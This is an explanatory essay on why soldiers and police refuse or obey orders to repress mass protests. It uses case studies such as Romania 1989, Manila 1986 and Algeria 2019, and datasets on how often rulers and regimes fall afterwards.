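# Security-force defection and the fall of regimes facing mass protest

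## Why rulers depend on enforcers, and what counts as defection

Rulers rely on enforcers, who are soldiers, police officers, militia members and secret-police agents, to carry out repression, the use or threat of force against the ruler's opponents. Security-force defection occurs when enforcers withhold that force. Defection can decide whether a ruler survives a mass protest, and Romania in 1989 is a well-documented example. On 17 December Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had led the communist state since 1965, held a conference call with his top generals about crowds in the western city of Timișoara. *Report says Ceausescu ordered shooting* (Warrick, 1990) described a transcript of the call that a Bucharest newspaper had just printed. Ceaușescu wanted soldiers, security troops and border guards to arm for combat and shoot without warning. He told the generals to report anyone who failed in his duty,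 and one of them answered that reinforcements with orders to shoot were already on the way. Troops killed demonstrators in Timișoara. But on 20 December the army there withdrew to its barracks, according to a dossier from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, and demonstrators declared the city liberated. Five days later soldiers tried Ceaușescu and shot him.

### The claim that force rests on opinion

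Ceaușescu could give the order, but he needed thousands of other people to carry it out. Étienne de la Boétie's *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1552, asked why whole nations suffer under a tyrant "who has no other power than the power they give him". He wrote that archers at the palace gate keep out the unarmed poor but can do little against well-armed plotters, and that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them. He argued that tyrants stay in power because a chain of people profit from their rule. Five or six men advise the ruler, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand more profit under the six hundred by governing provinces and handling public money. The numbers are illustrative, but each layer gains from the one above and depends on it for protection from the law. La Boétie thought the guards were part of this chain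 too, and that they put up with the ruler's ill treatment because he lets them mistreat people weaker than they are.

Nearly two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume generalized the point in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that because the governed always outnumber their governors, they have force on their side, and the governors have only opinion to support them. He applied this even to despots with armies. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks (the slave soldiers of Egypt) or his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion". By opinion Hume meant chiefly the beliefs that a government is to people's general advantage and that it has a right to rule, along with beliefs about the right to property.

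Hume thought fear and greed were only secondary sources of a ruler's power. He argued that nobody expects a reward from a ruler who does not already have some authority, which conflicts with la Boétie's chain of profit, at least as an account of how power begins. His argument about fear is more useful for understanding enforcers. A tyrant can physically harm only a few people himself, so anyone who fears him really fears the people who would act on his orders. His power to frighten therefore rests on what Hume called "the presumed opinion of others". Ceaușescu's threat to his generals fits this closely. To punish a soldier who would not shoot, Ceaușescu needed other people to report, arrest and guard the man. The threat worked only as long as each soldier expected the others to go along with it.

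Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent struggle, gave the idea its best-known modern form. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), he listed six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who obey, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and sanctions, meaning the punishments a ruler can apply. All six, including sanctions, depend on cooperation. Sharp conceded that a ruler who has lost much of the population can still use loyal police and soldiers to punish the rest. But he argued that something other than punishment must hold these forces together, and that this bond can weaken. He also argued that the capacity to punish depends on help from the wider society, which people can restrict or refuse. Soldiers and police may then grow lax or mutiny, and if enough people and institutions withhold their help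 for long enough, the ruler's power dissolves.

So the prediction is that a ruler cannot rule once enough enforcers refuse. Sharp did not say how many are enough. This is a weakness because, if a ruler survives a mutiny, a defender of the theory can always answer that too few took part. The claim becomes testable only when someone specifies which enforcers must refuse, and at what point in a crisis. It also does not imply that a ruler is safe as long as the enforcers obey. Hume's premise that force lies with the many assumes that one person can do only so much violence alone. Machine enforcers would make that assumption less secure.

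### The security apparatus and why the army comes last

Ordinary police usually meet a protest first, backed by riot units trained and equipped to handle crowds. Secret police watch opponents, infiltrate their groups and arrest organisers, and in many countries they also spy on the army. Militias are armed bodies, often part-time, that answer to the ruler or the ruling party. The regular army has the heaviest weapons but usually the least practice in using them on fellow citizens. In *Mass Protests and the Military*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) also include intelligence agencies and even hired thugs, and they call it a mistake to equate the army's conduct with that of the security forces in general. These forces can behave quite differently in the same week, although in Bucharest in December 1989 secret police, ordinary police and soldiers all fired on the crowds.

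Croissant and colleagues describe the army as a dictator's last line of defence, and rulers have several reasons to hold it back. Sending in the army shows that routine repression has failed. Members of the ruling group then find it harder to coordinate, generals can demand political and economic concessions in return for their help, and the risk of a massacre rises. Many rulers had also built specialised forces for internal security, which is why the armies of communist Eastern Europe and Tunisia mostly stayed out of it.

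Most soldiers regard police work as professionally degrading, according to *Staying Quartered* (Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham, 2014), though armies that have done it repeatedly may come to accept it as normal.

Researchers in this field call the moment when a ruler turns to the army the "endgame". As Croissant and colleagues define it, a mostly peaceful mass movement is demanding a change of regime, or at least the dictator's resignation. Any concessions and negotiations have failed to send people home, and the police and other domestic forces cannot contain the demonstrations. The dictator is still unwilling to resign and needs the army. Military force or the threat of it is then necessary for his survival, though it may not be sufficient. Pion-Berlin and colleagues use the term for much the same situation, but they include elected presidents, such as those of Argentina in 2001 and Ecuador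 in 2005, while Croissant and colleagues consider only autocracies.

The definition matters because it identifies the cases in which the army's choice is most important. A ruler whose police can clear the square does not need to find out what his soldiers would do. "Last" refers only to the order in which a ruler turns to his forces, and real crises follow that order only roughly. He may also turn to the army quickly. The uprising in Timișoara began with the arrest of a dissident priest on 16 December, and Ceaușescu was giving orders to the army the next day.

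### Where an order can fail

An order to shoot passes from the ruler to the top command, then to a unit commander, then to the person holding the gun. It can fail at any of these points, and a ruler who expects it to fail may never give it.

Enforcement fails most simply when senior commanders refuse orders. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who studies civil resistance, writes that in Tunisia in early 2011 senior commanders "allegedly" refused President Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali's orders for indiscriminate violence against unarmed protesters. They only refused, and did not join the demonstrators or threaten Ben Ali with force.

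In Manila in 1986, loyal commanders gave orders to attack, but the soldiers and pilots below them did not carry them out. Several senior officers had broken with President Ferdinand Marcos, and he sent tanks and armoured carriers against their camp. Civilians blocked the road and offered the soldiers food, cigarettes and flowers. Loyal commanders ordered the troops to clear the crowd with live fire and to attack the camp with mortars and cannon, regardless of who was in the way. According to Chenoweth, nuns knelt and prayed in front of the tanks, and the officer in charge told his superiors that his men were still trying to get into position. Marines took aim at the crowd, broke into tears and retreated. Pilots sent to attack the area refused to fire. One said he would inevitably kill civilians, and another said the crowd below him had formed the shape of a cross. The tanks withdrew without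 firing, and the Marcos government fell within days.

Because of the officer's excuse, his superiors received only a report of delay, and from a distance they could not tell whether he was stuck in traffic or disobeying out of conscience. A ruler can therefore lose control of a unit some time before he learns of it.

In Serbia, obedience broke down at the bottom of the chain of command. During the campaign that removed Slobodan Milošević in 2000, police heard radio orders to shoot at protesters marching on Belgrade and did nothing. One policeman later said the choice was easy because he knew his children were in the crowd.

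Ceaușescu seems to have understood at least part of the problem. He told his generals not to wait for further orders from Bucharest, which removed one point where the command to shoot could stall, but he still depended on soldiers to carry it out. The interior minister of the government that followed said that some soldiers had been unwilling to shoot a pregnant woman and that Ceaușescu's wife told them to run her down with a tank (Los Angeles Times, *Ceausescu’s Wife Ordered Tank Attacks on Women*). The minister had commanded the Bucharest garrison before siding with the crowds, so he had reasons to blame the couple.

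### Forms of defection

Enforcers who do not want to repress protesters have several options, which can usefully be ranked by how much they would suffer for each if the ruler stayed in power.

The least risky form of defection is shirking, or deliberate incompetence. Enforcers work slowly, call in sick or do the job badly, and can deny that they are disobeying. Chenoweth quotes the Serbian organiser Ivan Marović: "Insubordination is easy to punish, but incompetence is not." The Manila officer's trouble with his positions is an example of shirking.

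Open refusal is riskier for the enforcer, because he can no longer pretend to obey. He declines the order but does not join the opposition. When a whole army does this by remaining in barracks, Pion-Berlin and colleagues call it staying quartered. Such armies do not use or threaten force against the government, and they do not seek office. Staying quartered still violates civilian control, and the violation is grave for a president with no other force to call on. The armies of Czechoslovakia and East Germany stayed in their barracks in 1989, as South Korea's had in 1960.

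Desertion means leaving the force, and deserters who are caught usually face a military court. Enforcers who change sides go further by joining the ruler's opponents, often bringing their weapons. In Libya and Syria in 2011, soldiers who changed sides regrouped as armed challengers. Both rulers kept many loyal troops, and the peaceful campaigns gave way to civil war. The most extreme form of defection is a coup, in which officers try to remove the ruler and take power themselves, and can expect prison or death if they fail.

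This ranking is rough. Any act becomes less risky as more people join in, and those who carry out a successful coup may go unpunished. Riskier acts also don't always do more damage to the ruler. An army can bring down a president by staying in its barracks as surely as by arresting him, while thousands of scattered desertions may leave him in office. Chenoweth makes a related point about rank, that refusal by ordinary police can have the same political consequences as refusal by commanders.

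An army's conduct as an institution can differ from that of its individual members. Croissant and colleagues use "defection" only for the institution's conduct. In the softer form, which they call a loyalty shift, the military stops short of a coup but declines to use large-scale force for the ruler, either by staying in barracks or by signalling support for his opponents. Desertion by individuals is also defection in the wider sense of withholding force, but it works differently. In Syria, elite units obeyed Bashar al-Assad's orders to attack protesters, and significant numbers of soldiers deserted afterwards. In Beijing in June 1989, there were isolated reports of soldiers fraternising with demonstrators, but no intact unit went over to them, and the army killed hundreds of people.

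Some cases are hard to classify. Croissant and colleagues count Egypt in 2011 as a coup, because the generals pushed President Hosni Mubarak out. Pion-Berlin and colleagues place the same events among the armies that stayed quartered, because the soldiers had not fired on the crowds for him. Romania is even harder to classify under a single label, because soldiers fired on crowds in Bucharest only days before the army changed sides. Croissant and colleagues enter it as a loyalty shift, although they set out to record each army's initial reaction.

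### The fall of a ruler and the fall of a regime

A ruler falls when he loses office, while a regime falls when the rules and the group through which he governed come to an end. Often only the ruler falls. Sharp tends to treat the two as the same event, and he expected sustained refusal to bring "the end of the regime".

In Poland in 1970, the army and the national police bloodily put down an uprising of shipyard workers. Although the enforcers obeyed, the party leader, Władysław Gomułka, lost his post because his Politburo colleagues pushed him out. Communist rule continued for nearly two more decades. In October 1989, East German leaders also forced out their leader, Erich Honecker, fearing that his hard line against the protests would bring them all down, but their regime fell soon afterward.

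In Egypt, by contrast, the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces governed after Mubarak lost the presidency in February 2011. The generals permitted elections, which Mohamed Morsi won. General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi removed Morsi in another coup in July 2013 and became president the following year.

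## How often armies refuse, and how often the ruler then falls

Manila and Belgrade are famous partly because refusal worked there. To judge how common that outcome is, we need a list that also includes armies that fired and rulers who stayed. Croissant and colleagues compiled such a list for 1946 to 2014 and found forty endgames. Croissant, Eschenauer-Engler and Kuehn (2024) kept the same forty when they turned the project into a book, *Dictators' Endgames*.

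### Forty endgames

Croissant and colleagues began with NAVCO, a dataset of violent and nonviolent campaigns that Chenoweth helped to build. According to their appendix, they kept campaigns that were mainly nonviolent, had at least 1,000 participants, opposed the leader or government, and demanded a new regime or fundamental changes to institutions. They dropped any campaign that had faced less than medium-scale repression, since in an endgame the police have already tried force. They used other sources to extend the list from 2006 to 2014 and removed campaigns in democracies. Finally, they checked that each remaining case was a real endgame. Forty of 79 nonviolent campaigns against incumbent regimes qualified.

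For each endgame, they recorded whether the army's first response was a loyalty shift, a coup, or repression, which they defined as organised, large-scale military violence against the protesters. An army that fired on protesters in the first week and deserted the ruler in the sixth therefore counts as repressing.

The table below gives counts from their list of cases. Italics mark cases where the ruler was still in office a year later. A country counts as a democracy if it scores at least 6 on the Polity index, which runs from −10 to 10.

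| Army's first response | Ruler gone within a year | Democratic transition within three years | Democracy after five years | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty shift (15) | 13 | 12 | 12 | South Korea 1960, Argentina 1982, Philippines 1986, South Korea 1987, Czechoslovakia 1989, East Germany 1989, Romania 1989, *Albania 1990*, Bangladesh 1990, *Madagascar 1991*, Malawi 1993, Indonesia 1998, Serbia 2000, Kyrgyzstan 2005, Tunisia 2011 |
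| Repression (19) | 12 | 5 | 5 | Poland 1956, Venezuela 1958, Poland 1970, Greece 1973, Thailand 1973, Iran 1978, *South Korea 1980*, *Pakistan 1983*, Burma 1988, *China 1989*, Mali 1991, Thailand 1992, Nigeria 1993, *Burma 2007*, *Iran 2009*, *Bahrain 2011*, Libya 2011, *Syria 2011*, Yemen 2011 |
| Coup (6) | 6 | 2 | 1 (no figure for Burkina Faso) | Pakistan 1969, Sudan 1985, Haiti 1986, Egypt 2011, Egypt 2013, Burkina Faso 2014 |

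The article's text and table disagree in a few places, though not in ways that change the overall pattern. The text mentions fourteen loyalty shifts, but the table lists fifteen. The text omits Romania from the loyalty shifts that failed to bring a timely transition, although the table shows no transition there within three years. The text also describes a transition in Pakistan after the 1969 coup, but the table shows none.

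Of the 40 armies, 21 defected in one form or the other, but the share varied over time. Eleven of the fifteen loyalty shifts happened between 1982 and 1998. In the eight endgames from 2011 to 2014, every army except Tunisia's either repressed the protesters or staged a coup.

Rulers whose armies shifted loyalty left within a year in 87 per cent of cases, against 63 per cent of those whose armies repressed. The gap is in the expected direction but smaller than the usual accounts suggest. By a Fisher exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. Democratic transitions followed in 12 of 15 cases where the army shifted loyalty and 5 of 19 where it repressed, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 200 by the same test. Endgames are not random draws, so these probabilities are only a rough guide. Still, the army's first response is much more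 closely associated with whether the regime became a democracy than with whether the ruler fell.

All fifteen rulers who faced a loyalty shift were out of office within about two years, including the two who initially survived it. Ramiz Alia of Albania allowed political liberalization and resigned after the opposition won the election of March 1992. Didier Ratsiraka of Madagascar gave in to the protesters' demands in October 1991 and lost a presidential runoff in February 1993.

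The ruler fell in every coup, but this is less informative than it seems because the purpose of a coup is to remove the ruler. In Haiti, Jean-Claude Duvalier had already fled to France when General Henri Namphy took over.

### Rulers who fell although their armies fired

Twelve rulers left office within a year even though their armies had initially used force to defend them. These cases need explaining if defection decides which rulers stay in power.

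In some of them, defection came later. In Venezuela in 1958, parts of a deeply divided military cracked down on an uprising against the dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez. Officers' rivalries and discontent with him then led to mutinies, and he fled once he had lost much of the army. Mali followed a similar course in 1991. Croissant and colleagues count it as repression because of how the army first responded, but the political scientist Neu (2018) treats it as a clear case of defection because soldiers led by Lieutenant Colonel Amadou Toumani Touré arrested President Moussa Traoré.

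In Iran in 1978–79, the ruler fell before his army abandoned the regime. Troops shot into a crowd in Tehran's Jaleh Square on 8 September 1978 and kept firing on demonstrators during the autumn. The protests grew anyway, strikes cut off most of the country's oil exports, and conscripts deserted in rising numbers. Mohammad Reza Shah, who was ill with cancer, left the country on 16 January 1979. (Croissant and colleagues put his flight in 1978.) The high command still backed the government he left behind. In February, air force technicians at a base in Tehran mutinied, and civilians took up arms with them. On 11 February the commanders declared the army neutral, and the monarchy collapsed the same day. The commanders' defection therefore explains the fall of the regime better than it explains the Shah's departure.

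In Libya and Yemen in 2011, the army split and the ruler also faced pressure from abroad. Libyan soldiers fought on both sides of a civil war, and NATO aircraft bombed Muammar Gaddafi's forces for months before rebels killed him. In Yemen, a powerful general, Ali Mohsen al-Ahmar, joined the opposition with his troops in March. President Ali Abdullah Saleh held on until November, when he signed an agreement to hand over power, brokered by neighbouring Gulf states.

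Thai soldiers used lethal force against crowds in Bangkok in 1973, but King Bhumibol intervened, and the military ruler, Thanom Kittikachorn, resigned and left the country. In May 1992 the army cracked down hard on behalf of General Suchinda Kraprayoon, and the palace again made the ruler step down.

In Poland, too, party colleagues removed the leader, in both 1956 and 1970, though the army had not refused to fire in either year. In June 1956 the army killed protesting workers in Poznań, and that October the party leadership replaced Edward Ochab with Gomułka. After the shootings of 1970, Gomułka's colleagues removed him as well.

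In Greece, Burma and Nigeria, military regimes changed their leaders but continued to repress. A week after tanks crushed a student occupation in Athens in November 1973, hardline officers overthrew the dictator Georgios Papadopoulos because they thought he was too soft. Sein Lwin of Burma resigned in August 1988, days after his troops shot protesters. The army took power openly the next month and shot more. Nigeria's General Ibrahim Babangida stepped aside in August 1993, and another general, Sani Abacha, was ruling by November. The Greek case counts as defection if the definition includes coups, but the officers who overthrew Papadopoulos were not refusing to use force on the crowd.

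As a rough check, if we exclude Venezuela, Iran and Mali, where defection came later, 9 of the remaining 16 rulers whose armies repressed still fell within a year. If we also exclude Libya, Yemen and Syria, whose armies split in 2011, 7 of 13 did. So about half of the rulers fell within a year even where the army mostly held together and obeyed.

GIGA's *The Dictator's Endgame*, a project summary from a research institute in Hamburg, makes the strongest version of the claim about defection, that the military determines the outcomes of peaceful mass protests in dictatorships. That is too strong as a claim about the fate of individual rulers. A ruler in an endgame rarely survives his army's refusal, but he can still fall if it obeys, because a king or a Politburo can remove him too. The claim holds up better for regimes. Of the twelve rulers who fell after repression, seven left without any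 democratic transition in the next three years, and GIGA (2019) reports that the usual successor was another dictator who had won a struggle within the elite.

Gomułka's colleagues may have removed him because they doubted that the soldiers would shoot a second time. A defender of the strong claim could then argue that fear of a future refusal brought him down. The forty cases cannot test this explanation because they record what armies did, not what politicians expected them to do.

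### Whether refusal causes the fall

Rulers often fall after a loyalty shift, but this does not by itself show that the shift caused the fall, since an army may abandon a ruler because he is already losing. Dworschak's "Jumping on the Bandwagon" (2020) connects defection with soldiers' judgement of whether unrest threatens the government's survival. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* summarizes his argument as saying that security forces estimate who is likely to win and then decide whether to join the uprising. If he is right, some of the thirteen rulers who fell after a loyalty shift would have fallen anyway, perhaps a few weeks later and after more deaths.

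Crowd size is another complication. Neu finds that larger campaigns make military defection more likely. Larger crowds also frighten a ruler's civilian allies and stop the economy. Crowd size could therefore explain why defection and the ruler's fall occur together, even if neither causes the other.

The dataset includes only endgames, crises in which the ruler is already in serious trouble whatever his army does. The overall exit rate of 78 per cent that Croissant and colleagues report therefore applies to rulers in that position, not to all rulers who face protests. They cite figures showing that, of all autocratic leaders who lost power between 1950 and 2012, only 7 per cent fell to nonviolent mass protest, while a third fell to coups.

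Belarus in 2020 shows what such a list can miss. Alexander Lukashenko claimed about 80 per cent of the vote in the presidential election of 9 August, and very large crowds demanded that he leave office. Riot police and interior troops beat protesters and detained thousands of them. Some policemen resigned, and a few filmed themselves throwing away their uniforms, but no unit changed sides. Because these forces kept obeying orders, Lukashenko stayed in power without having to rely on the regular army. The endgame definition, applied strictly, would probably exclude him. The dataset would then omit a ruler who survived because these forces obeyed him, and so may understate how much police loyalty protects rulers.

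The best-known estimate of the effect of defection comes from Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008). It covers a wider set of cases, 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, including armed rebellions and campaigns against foreign occupation. They found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. They counted as defection only a large-scale, systematic breakdown in the execution of orders, not routine desertion by individuals. They concluded that defection made success forty-six times more likely, based on an analysis of 94 nonviolent campaigns that also took account of regime violence, foreign support, sanctions, the length of the campaign and how democratic the government was.

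The figure of 46 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If a campaign without defection is as likely to succeed as to fail, its odds are 1 to 1. Defection would raise them to 46 to 1, which increases the chance of success from 50 per cent to about 98 per cent. That is a very large effect, but it only about doubles the chance. A forty-six-fold rise in probability would be possible only if campaigns without defection succeeded about 2 per cent of the time or less. Many of them succeeded, since only about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns had seen large-scale defection. An estimate this extreme, from 94 campaigns, also suggests that very few failed after a defection, so reclassifying a handful of cases could change it a good deal.

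For violent campaigns the corresponding ratio was about 2, too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. When Stephan and Chenoweth pooled the campaigns of both kinds that faced a violent crackdown, the ratio was 4.4.

They also say that their design cannot establish causation, because it does not record the order of events. Each campaign appears once, in its peak year, and a defection counts if it happened at any point before the campaign ended. A garrison that changed sides on the last afternoon is therefore counted the same way as one whose refusal weeks earlier changed the course of the crisis. They acknowledge a further bias towards success, since campaigns that a government crushed at the start often leave no record.

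Stephan and Chenoweth also measure defection differently from Croissant and colleagues, which makes the two results hard to combine. They say that many of the European revolutions of 1989 occurred without security-force defection, while Croissant and colleagues count Czechoslovakia and East Germany as loyalty shifts.

More recent research has improved the measurement of defection without settling its effect on rulers. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, agreed that defection substantially raises a nonviolent campaign's chances, and found that it also ends the campaign relatively quickly. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, studied the causes of disloyalty rather than its effect on rulers. They found that nonviolent campaigns make shirking, open criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support more likely, while soldiers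 desert and change sides more often during violent campaigns. This may help explain why Stephan and Chenoweth, using a single yes-or-no measure, found no significant link between nonviolent methods and defection. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues (2026), in *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013*, have since introduced a dataset that should make it easier to estimate how each kind of disloyalty affects outcomes.

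For now, the most persuasive evidence that refusals help bring down rulers comes from individual crises where the order of events is clear. In Manila, the refusals came first and Marcos fell within days, and they probably played a large part in his fall.

### From refusal to exit

An army's refusal brings down a ruler only through how other people react to it, and the crowd usually reacts first. In Tunisia in 2011, soldiers climbed out of their armoured vehicles and posed for photographs with demonstrators. People who had stayed at home for fear of being shot could see this and conclude that protesting had become less dangerous.

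Ministers, party officials and businessmen support the ruler because they expect money, posts and protection in return. In the GIGA project's case studies of Burma, Sudan and East Germany, dictators fell when they could no longer convince the generals that they would pay them well for loyalty and punish them severely for disloyalty. The same reasoning should apply to civilian allies. They have little reason to trust promises from a ruler who may be gone next month, and those who leave early can hope for better terms from his successor.

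Eventually the ruler has no one to arrest defectors or keep a crowd out of his residence. Exile then becomes attractive while he still has people willing to help him leave. Ben Ali accepted refuge in Saudi Arabia at about this point.

The sequence can stop partway. Concessions kept Alia and Ratsiraka in power for more than a year longer. Assad retained enough loyal units in 2011 to protect himself. The order can also differ. In Poland, the regime's allies defected while the army was still obeying orders.

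In Algeria in 2019, President Abdelaziz Bouteflika fell quickly and with almost no bloodshed after his allies in the military command abandoned him. In February, crowds protested against his plan to run for a fifth term, and concessions, including the prime minister's resignation, did not end the protests. On 26 March the army chief, Ahmed Gaid Salah, called on the Constitutional Council to declare the president unfit for office, and Bouteflika resigned a week later.

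GZERO Media (2019) described the army as siding with the protesters rather than gunning them down. That is accurate but incomplete, because the generals also had their own position to protect. The protesters' demand for an end to the whole system threatened the officers' privileges and their access to oil income. BTI Blog's *Endgames* (2020) argues that removing President Bouteflika let the security elite protect those privileges and get rid of rivals inside the ruling coalition. A military court later convicted his brother Said, whom many regarded as the real power behind the ailing president. The generals who had helped to run the regime stayed after Bouteflika fell.

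### What follows a loyalty shift and what follows a coup

Twelve of the fifteen loyalty shifts led to a democratic transition within three years, compared with two of the six coups. Both of those two democracies later fell, Sudan's to another coup in 1989 and Burkina Faso's when soldiers overthrew its elected president in January 2022.

Part of the reason is probably that officers who stage a coup hold power afterwards and have to decide to give it up, while officers who only refuse to shoot leave the government to someone else. GIGA notes that a junta can also have to put down protests that have continued and now target the junta itself. But armies that shift loyalty may already differ from armies that stage coups. In Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Serbia the military had never had much political power, so democracy may have had better prospects there whatever the army did.

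Croissant and colleagues found that in about half of the transitions that followed a loyalty shift, the military secured significant privileges for itself. Coups later ended democratic governments in South Korea in 1961 and Madagascar in 2009.

Using data on nonviolent revolutions from 1945 to 2013, Ashley finds in the *Journal of Peace Research* that security-force defection makes later coups and civil wars more likely and leaves the new regime less democratic. This need not contradict Croissant and colleagues, because the two studies make different comparisons. Ashley compares successful revolutions with and without defection, while Croissant and colleagues compare loyalty shifts with repression and coups, including cases in which the protesters lost. An army's defection could therefore help a movement win and still make the democracy that follows more fragile.

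Neu suggests that the danger depends on how the army defects. When the leadership brings the whole army over, it stays strong enough to control what comes next. In Mali, officers set up a governing council of seventeen officers and admitted civilians only when the opposition forced them to. When the army splits, it is too divided to dictate terms. Her example is Bangladesh in 1990, where junior officers turned against President Hussain Muhammad Ershad while their seniors stayed loyal. She says the new civilian government then established oversight of the army. Croissant and colleagues, however, list Bangladesh among the countries where elected governments failed, at least at first, to bring the army fully under control.

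### Cases since 2014

The dataset stops in 2014 and covers only autocracies, so it leaves out Nepal's crisis of September 2025. The police obeyed the government on 8 September, shooting at young people who were protesting against corruption and a ban on social media and killing at least nineteen. The killings brought out much larger crowds the next day, more than the police could handle. Protesters burned the parliament and other government buildings, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army did not put down the crowds for him. It flew ministers to safety, took charge of security that night and hosted talks that led to an interim government under Sushila Karki, a former chief justice.

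The table lists Nepal with seven other prominent crises. These eight were not chosen by the dataset's rules, so the proportions among them can't be used to estimate how often armies refuse or how often rulers then fall.

| Crisis | What the enforcers did | The ruler | The regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan 2019 | The army staged a coup | Omar al-Bashir lost office and his liberty | Officers took over |
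| Algeria 2019 | The army chief called for the president's removal | Bouteflika resigned | Survived |
| Belarus 2020 | Police and interior troops repressed; a few resigned | Lukashenko stayed | Survived |
| Myanmar 2021 | The army, which had just seized power, repressed; some soldiers deserted | Min Aung Hlaing stayed | The junta survived |
| Bangladesh 2024 | The army stopped defending the prime minister | Sheikh Hasina fled | Fell; an interim government took over |
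| Nepal 2025 | Police fired; the army did not put down the crowds | Oli resigned | The constitution survived |
| Madagascar 2025 | An army unit joined the protesters, and officers took power | Andry Rajoelina fled | Fell; officers took over |
| Iran 2026 | Security forces fired on protesters | The protests did not unseat Ali Khamenei | Survived the protests |

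## Why commanders abandon or defend a ruler

In Algeria in 2019 and Nepal in 2025, a few senior officers decided whether the army would defend the government. An officer in that position can compare what he keeps if the ruler survives with what he keeps if the ruler falls. He could lose his office, his pension and often a share in the army's businesses. He also wants to stay out of prison and have an army that still obeys him afterwards.

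Suppose a general values his position at 100 if he defends the ruler and the ruler survives, and at 0 if he defends the ruler and the ruler falls. If he abandons the ruler, who will then almost certainly fall, he expects his position to be worth 60. He should expect to do better by defending the ruler only if the ruler's chance of surviving is above 60 per cent. More generally, that chance must exceed (A − F) / (S − F), where A is the value of his position if he abandons the ruler, S is its value if he defends a ruler who survives, and F is its value if he defends one who falls. If he expects the next government to put him on trial, A may drop to 20, and he will then defend a ruler with only a one in four chance of surviving.

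The same comparison can account for conscience. A general who hates the idea of killing civilians loses something by shooting whether or not the ruler survives, which lowers both S and F. If he sets that loss above 40, he won't defend the ruler, however likely the ruler is to survive. His decision also depends on whether he expects his soldiers to fire, because the ruler is much less likely to survive if they refuse. Researchers disagree mainly about which of these considerations matters most.

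### How officers got their posts

The political scientist Eva Bellin argued in *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2012) that a commander's willingness to shoot protesters depends heavily on how the army recruits and promotes. In what she calls an institutionalized army, officers rise by performance, and rules forbid them to prey on civilians. They have careers of their own and can imagine keeping them under another government. In a patrimonial army, the ruler promotes relatives, cronies and members of his sect. These officers, many of whom grow rich through their posts, expect a change of regime to ruin them.

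Bellin's other main factor is the crowd. Generals can justify shooting a few violent attackers as a matter of security, but shooting thousands of peaceful people damages the army's standing. It also tests discipline, especially if the protesters resemble the soldiers.

She distinguished between the two kinds of army in 2004 and, by her own summary, already placed Egypt and Tunisia among the more institutionalized cases, so she did not invent the categories to fit what happened in 2011. But the theory works best where all the factors favor the same choice. She concedes that Egypt's officers also profited from business ties to the regime, which made their choice "quite indeterminate" on her account.

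Evidence from a wider set of cases supports her argument only in part. Croissant and colleagues found that the army repressed in only three of twelve endgames under personal rulers, where patrimonial armies ought to be common. This tests her argument only indirectly, because a ruler can govern personally without filling the army with his relatives. They also found that the protest movement was diverse and fairly similar to the military in 19 of the 21 cases where the army defected, but also in 15 of the 19 where it repressed. A broad-based crowd may make generals hesitate, but it does not reliably predict whether they will defect or repress.

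### Unity, grievances and the army's idea of its job

Barany (2013), in *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions*, ranks a longer list of causes. Conditions inside the armed forces come first, followed by the army's relations with the state, then society, then the outside world. The top factor is internal cohesion, since armies can split by religion or ethnicity, by rank, between services, or between favoured units and the rest. Next come how well the regime treats the army and whether the generals think the regime is legitimate. Officers' training abroad is near the bottom. In an interview with the Oklahoma radio station KGOU (2016), Barany again called cohesion probably the most important question.

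Cohesion mostly helps predict whether an army will act together, and is a poor guide to which side it will take. Barany writes that a united army will either support the regime or not. Burma's generals were united in 2007, and they crushed the protests. His questions about the army's treatment and the regime's legitimacy look more useful for predicting which side it will choose. *Comparing the Arab Revolts* (Barany 2011) had opened its list of questions with legitimacy. Barany also warns that the importance of each factor varies from country to country, which is sensible but makes the ranking hard to refute.

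One of Barany's less prominent factors helps to explain what happened in Iran in 1979. The Shah personally oversaw every promotion above the rank of major in an army of 400,000, and he had never allowed his generals to make large decisions. Barany thinks this left them close to paralysed when they had to make a very large one.

Pion-Berlin and colleagues compared seven armies that disobeyed with three that obeyed. The armies of Serbia (2000), Argentina (2001), Georgia (2003), Ukraine (2004), Ecuador (2005), Tunisia (2011) and Egypt (2011) disobeyed, while those of Bolivia (2003), Iran (2009) and Bahrain (2011) obeyed. The table gives the number of armies in which they found each of five conditions.

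| Condition | Disobeyed (7) | Obeyed (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Considered internal policing inappropriate for the army | 7 | 0 |
| Felt responsible to the people more than to the regime | 6 | 0 |
| Was dissatisfied with pay, equipment or budget | 5, and partly in 2 more | 0 |
| Had no legal basis for the mission | 4 | 0 |
| Had internal divisions that discouraged a crackdown | 3 | 0 |

Material grievances often came from comparison with other groups. Serbian soldiers, for example, resented large pay rises for the police. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, by contrast, had ties to more than a hundred companies with estimated revenue above $12 billion a year. In Ukraine and Georgia, the security forces were divided, and some units that were ready to act for the president held back when they saw that they might have to fight other units.

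This pattern is too clean to show which condition determines what an army does, and Pion-Berlin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether all five must operate together. Their reasoning also risks being circular, because they judged an army's sense of its duty partly from its public statements, and generals who have decided not to shoot have an obvious reason to announce that they serve the people. Legality seems the least decisive of the five, because the armies of Georgia, Egypt and Ecuador refused even though the law allowed their presidents to use them.

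### Why generals and soldiers choose differently

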